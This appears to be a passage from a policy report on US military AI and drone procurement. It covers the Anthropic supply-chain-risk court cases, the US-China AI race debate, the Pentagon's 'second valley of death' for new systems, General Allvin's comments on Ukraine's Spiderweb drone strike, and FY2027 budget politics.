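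Hegseth issued the designations under two laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation," as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on October 13, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's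 Case Next?* that it would probably agree to hear the case.

By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the transfer to other companies' models. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the change hadn't hampered operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Sankar has reason to reassure the Pentagon, which is a Palantir customer. But if he is right, Anthropic's refusal did the military little harm and probably did little to restrain it.

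### Does racing help or hurt?

People who favor speed argue that China will build military AI whatever the United States does, so time spent on extra testing or diplomacy gives China an advantage. Feith's case for export controls assumes the same rivalry. Pentagon officials often present AI in these terms. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, joined a panel on "competitive advantage over China," listed in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025).

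Scharre's own assessment partly supports this side. In April he judged that the US military was ahead of its competitors in using the most advanced AI in real operations, but that the technology spreads quickly. In June Scharre (2026) warned that the United States would not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. A short lead is a reason to hurry, but also to seek agreement on rules now, while the United States has more experience than its rivals and more to bargain with.

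Shanahan thinks the hurry is dangerous, partly because of unofficial talks he has had with Chinese experts. They told him they hear only about how much AI the United States is using against Iran. They assume it will use AI everywhere, including in its nuclear forces, despite American denials, and conclude that China has to keep up. This is one participant's account, and his Chinese counterparts have an obvious interest in presenting their country's buildup as a reaction. Still, such a belief about American plans could start a race even if it is mistaken.

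The evidence on accidents is firmer. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, even though people were involved in both decisions. According to Scharre's March article, the operators didn't understand what the system was doing, partly because of automation. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre also compared two cyberweapons. Stuxnet, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries but did no collateral damage because its designers had included safeguards. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. These cases show that automated weapons can fail badly and that precautions help. But none of them led to a war between major powers, so they are much weaker evidence about escalation.

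The Iran war does little to show that speed alone is enough. Shanahan questioned the boast of hitting a thousand targets a day, since hitting the right ten might achieve more. After more than three months, there was only a shaky ceasefire, and Iran had done serious damage with cheap drones that apparently used no AI. But Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, and the campaign might have gone worse without AI.

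Scharre doubts that the Pentagon has to choose between speed and caution. He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing procedures and a military culture that resists change, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethics policies. If he is right, the Pentagon could test its models properly and still field them sooner by fixing how it buys them. He led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, so he has some reason to think such rules cause little delay. Data on how long weapons wait for the reviews the directive requires would be a good test of his claim.

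## The case for buying and fielding new weapons faster

Supporters of faster buying and fielding believe the United States already has most of the military technology it needs. New weapons reach the forces late, or only in small numbers, because the Pentagon plans its budgets years ahead, its purchasing system favors existing programs, and factories can't expand quickly. In CNAS's *Manufacturing a New National Security* (2026), James Swartout and Nick Doucette assume that Americans are good at inventing weapons. The open questions for them are whether factories can keep up and whether Washington will place large orders early, without waiting for a crisis to begin.

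Paperwork is only part of the problem. According to Pentagon testimony in March to the House Armed Services Committee (2026), China has nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing output and the United States has 17 percent, and more than 400,000 American defense manufacturing jobs are vacant. Better purchasing rules won't fill those jobs, but companies may recruit and train more people if they can count on orders.

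At the 2026 conference, Senator Ruben Gallego said the war in Ukraine had shown that the United States was "way behind the curve" in getting new technology to its troops. CNAS posted the remark as a comment on AI. Gallego was comparing American forces with an army that redesigns its drones in the middle of a war. That is a much harder standard than the one Scharre used in April, when he judged that the US military led its competitors in using the most advanced AI in real operations. In its summary of a separate event, the Ronald Reagan Institute (2026) also described Gallego's view of American innovation as markedly more critical than that of the senator who appeared with him. CNAS posted nothing that Senator Joni Ernst said about technology.

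### How a proven system fails to become a program

Later that morning, Becca Wasser, Susanna Blume, Veronica Daigle and a fourth speaker discussed "A New American Defense Industrial Base". The fourth speaker, whom CNAS's posts identify only by the handle @bk31, said that even a technology "proven with the warfighter" may never reach the scale at which major program offices buy it. This was probably Brian Katz, a mission director at the venture-backed defense company Vannevar. The initials match, and Katz had made the same argument four weeks earlier in CNAS's *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026).

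Katz calls this the second valley of death. The first lies between a prototype and production, and he thinks more companies now get across it. What happens next, in his account, is roughly this:

1. A military command tries the new system, finds it useful and buys some, typically for tens of millions of dollars a year.
2. To grow further, the company needs a program of record, an established purchase with $100 million or more over several years in the Pentagon's five-year budget plan. The command rarely controls that kind of money.
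3. A program office does control it, but the people there have more reason to carry out their existing purchases than to take on a newcomer.
4. The budget seldom contains new money, so somebody has to shrink or end an older program, whose contractors and political supporters resist.
5. The decision moves up to the service's headquarters and Congress. More people can now block it, and fewer of them will answer for what happens in the field.

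A company stuck at this point depends on annual renewals. It can't justify a new factory, and its investors may eventually give up. Katz wants the Pentagon to name an official responsible for each system once it reaches production, and to review the budget whenever a system succeeds in the field. He also wants Congress to provide temporary funding, with a deadline for deciding whether to expand, postpone or end the purchase.

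The account is plausible, but Katz doesn't say how many good systems were lost this way. Start-ups' share of Pentagon contract spending more than doubled, from 0.6 percent in 2024 to 1.3 percent in 2025, though it is still small. A system that impresses one unit may also be a poor purchase for a whole service, which would have to pay for training, repairs and security. Some of the people who can reject a system are there to check whether it is worth buying on that scale.

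Katz has a commercial interest in the answer, since companies like Vannevar would benefit. He is also a Navy Reserve officer serving with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If he was the fourth panelist, he was the closest thing to a serving Pentagon official in CNAS's posts from that day.

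Daigle said new companies in the industrial base need a chance to earn revenue and grow if the current excitement is to last. She is a partner at Red Cell Partners, which builds and invests in start-ups, and previously worked for Boeing and as an assistant secretary of defense. In CNAS's *Opposites Attract (and Execute)* (2026), she and her colleague Grace Newsom reported that venture investment in defense technology had reached almost $40 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, up from $18 billion a year earlier. Established prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, still had 92 percent of its contracts. Investors who have put in that much money need large Pentagon orders, even for products that may not deserve them.

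Blume, a CNAS fellow, wanted the Pentagon to spend less time building budgets and more time checking that it gets what it pays for. Such checks could be as uncomfortable for start-ups as for Boeing. Her position is unsurprising given that she once ran the Pentagon office that scrutinizes costs and programs. She wrote the opening and closing essays of the CNAS series that included Katz's and Daigle's, and companies helped pay for that series.

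In the closing essay, CNAS's *Where Do We Go from Here?* (2026), Blume argued that established contractors largely deliver what the Pentagon says it wants, so part of the problem is that the Pentagon doesn't know what it wants or explains it badly. She also warned that stretched supply chains limit how far companies can respond even to clear orders. CNAS's posts contain no rule from Wasser, but she and Philip Sheers recommended consistent demand, new manufacturing methods and more competition in an earlier report, which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes.

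### What did General Allvin say about Ukraine's drones?

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. The operation, called Spiderweb, used 117 drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* One of the bases, Belaya, is more than 2,600 miles from Ukraine. The drones destroyed more than a dozen heavy bombers and surveillance aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts Weigh in on Lessons Learned From Ukraine's Drone Attack* adds that Russia might have to scrap some of the damaged aircraft because the drones hit the part of the frame that carries their weight.

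Two days later General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, discussed the attack with Stacie Pettyjohn, the director of CNAS's defense program, in the session *The Future of Warfare* (CNAS, 2025). Because of his position, his answer is evidence of the Air Force's view, but news outlets disagree on what he said. Air Force Times (2025) reported that he called the strike a "wake-up moment" for militaries around the world. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quoted him as saying "I wouldn't say it's a wake-up moment." Washington Examiner's *Ukrainian drone attack on Russian aircraft represents 'a wake-up moment' for US* quoted him as saying "I would say it's a wake-up moment now."

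ExchangeMonitor and the Examiner both report that Allvin went on to say "we've been awake" and called the strike an "eyebrow-raising moment" instead. That only makes sense if he was rejecting the phrase "wake-up moment." The Examiner's "now" may be a mishearing of "no." If so, Allvin began to call the strike a wake-up moment and then corrected himself, and all three reports have some basis. Only the recording can confirm his exact words, but his meaning is fairly clear, and the Air Force Times version is probably the misleading one.

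Allvin said the Air Force's leaders had always known they needed to harden their bases, meaning to protect aircraft and equipment against attack. By that account, they understood the problem before the strike but hadn't yet fixed it. That is a more awkward admission than having missed the danger, and a better example of what the reformers who want faster buying complain about.

Allvin wanted the Air Force to defend against such attacks and to learn from this one by building forces that could create similar dilemmas for an adversary. He thought Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system for the United States, might eventually stop close-range drones, but he didn't expect its first phase to do so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome to Counter Ukraine-Inspired Attacks, USAF Boss Says*.

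Some of Allvin's other comments from that week are easy to attribute to CNAS by mistake. On June 2, at the AI+ Expo in Washington, he said the pace of innovation in Ukraine should "humble us." He also called that day for balancing expensive aircraft against cheap, expendable ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin* places that comment at a forum called the Exchange on Innovation and National Security.

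### Cheap drones and costly aircraft

General CQ Brown, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Allvin's predecessor as Air Force chief, closed the 2026 conference in conversation with Pettyjohn. "To project global power, it's going to take more than drones," he said. His biography on the conference page says he sits on an advisory board at Shield Capital, a venture firm that invests in defense technology, and advises McKinsey and several private companies. His defense of crewed aircraft doesn't obviously help a firm that backs start-ups, but one would expect it from someone who spent nearly 40 years in the Air Force.

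Spiderweb supports both sides of this disagreement. Ukraine destroyed bombers with drones that cost a tiny fraction as much, and Russia will find those bombers very hard to replace. But small drones have a short range. These reached Belaya because people drove them most of the way, and an American commander striking across the Pacific can't count on that. Crewed aircraft can be destroyed before they take off, so the case for them depends on protecting them on the ground.

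On that point Brown and Allvin largely agree. Brown wanted the United States to become a "hard target" and to decide which military and economic sites most need protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *US 'should not be surprised' if there's a domestic drone attack* (2026). He expected this to be harder at home than in the deserts and oceans where American forces usually operate, because the United States has large population centers. Debris from a drone shot down over a city can injure people below.

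Progress in the year between the two sessions looks limited. In March 2026 unauthorized drones repeatedly flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, the home of the B-52 bomber, and during the war Iran hit an American E-3 radar aircraft with missiles and drones. To improve protection, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) recommended several layers of defense, including microwave weapons and AI-enabled sensors, along with antiaircraft guns and rockets that the military could field immediately.

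Neither general said how much of the budget should go to drones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closer on June 12, the day after Brown spoke, at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. He said that if Congress refused the extra money the administration wanted, the Pentagon would consider how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones. Freedberg (2026) reported the remarks in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

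### What the Pentagon and Congress did

The Pentagon moved in the direction the speakers wanted. A presidential order and a Pentagon memo promoted "drone dominance" and expanded the list of drones the military has vetted, according to Autonomy Global's *From Executive Orders to "Drone Dominance"*. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon planned to field one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, in four phases. The Pentagon also deployed a one-way attack drone based on an Iranian design, and by June 2026 it had begun receiving small drones under the new program. Quantity is still a problem, as the Pentagon estimates that American industry can build only 100,000 drones a year, according to American Affairs.

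On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of Pentagon purchasing, intended to bring more companies into the defense industrial base, make orders steadier and attract more private investment. The Pentagon merged the Navy's four innovation offices into one and put six others under its chief technology officer, and the Army started a $750 million program called FUZE. Katz thought the overhaul identified the right problem, but in May he found many promising reforms "more on paper than in portfolios." Congress had meanwhile let two research funding programs for small companies lapse. They were on pause as of February 2026, which cut off one of the usual ways for a start-up to reach the Pentagon.

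The budgets did less to provide the steady demand that the panelists and Brown asked for. When Allvin spoke in June 2025, the military was operating under its first full-year continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely extends the previous year's spending and makes new purchases harder to start. For 2026, the administration asked for regular defense spending to grow more slowly than inflation and put the larger increases into one-time funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes both years' budgets.

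For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $1.15 trillion in regular funding and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Much of the money for drones and munitions was in the reconciliation request. On June 9, two days before the conference, the Republican senators Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell indicated that the Senate was unlikely to pass that part. A drone maker could therefore still lack an order that a bank would lend against, despite the large sum in the president's request.

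The Senate committee tried to move more of this spending into the regular budget, arguing that "one-time infusions of cash alone" wouldn't bring lasting progress. It recommended about $92 billion above the regular request for priorities including munitions, drones, defenses against drones, and shipbuilding. But its total of just under $1.073 trillion is almost exactly what the president had asked for in that bill, which implies cuts of similar size elsewhere. This is a very large version of the trade Katz describes.

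These were recommendations, and three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the request by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). On October 14, two weeks into fiscal year 2027, Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).
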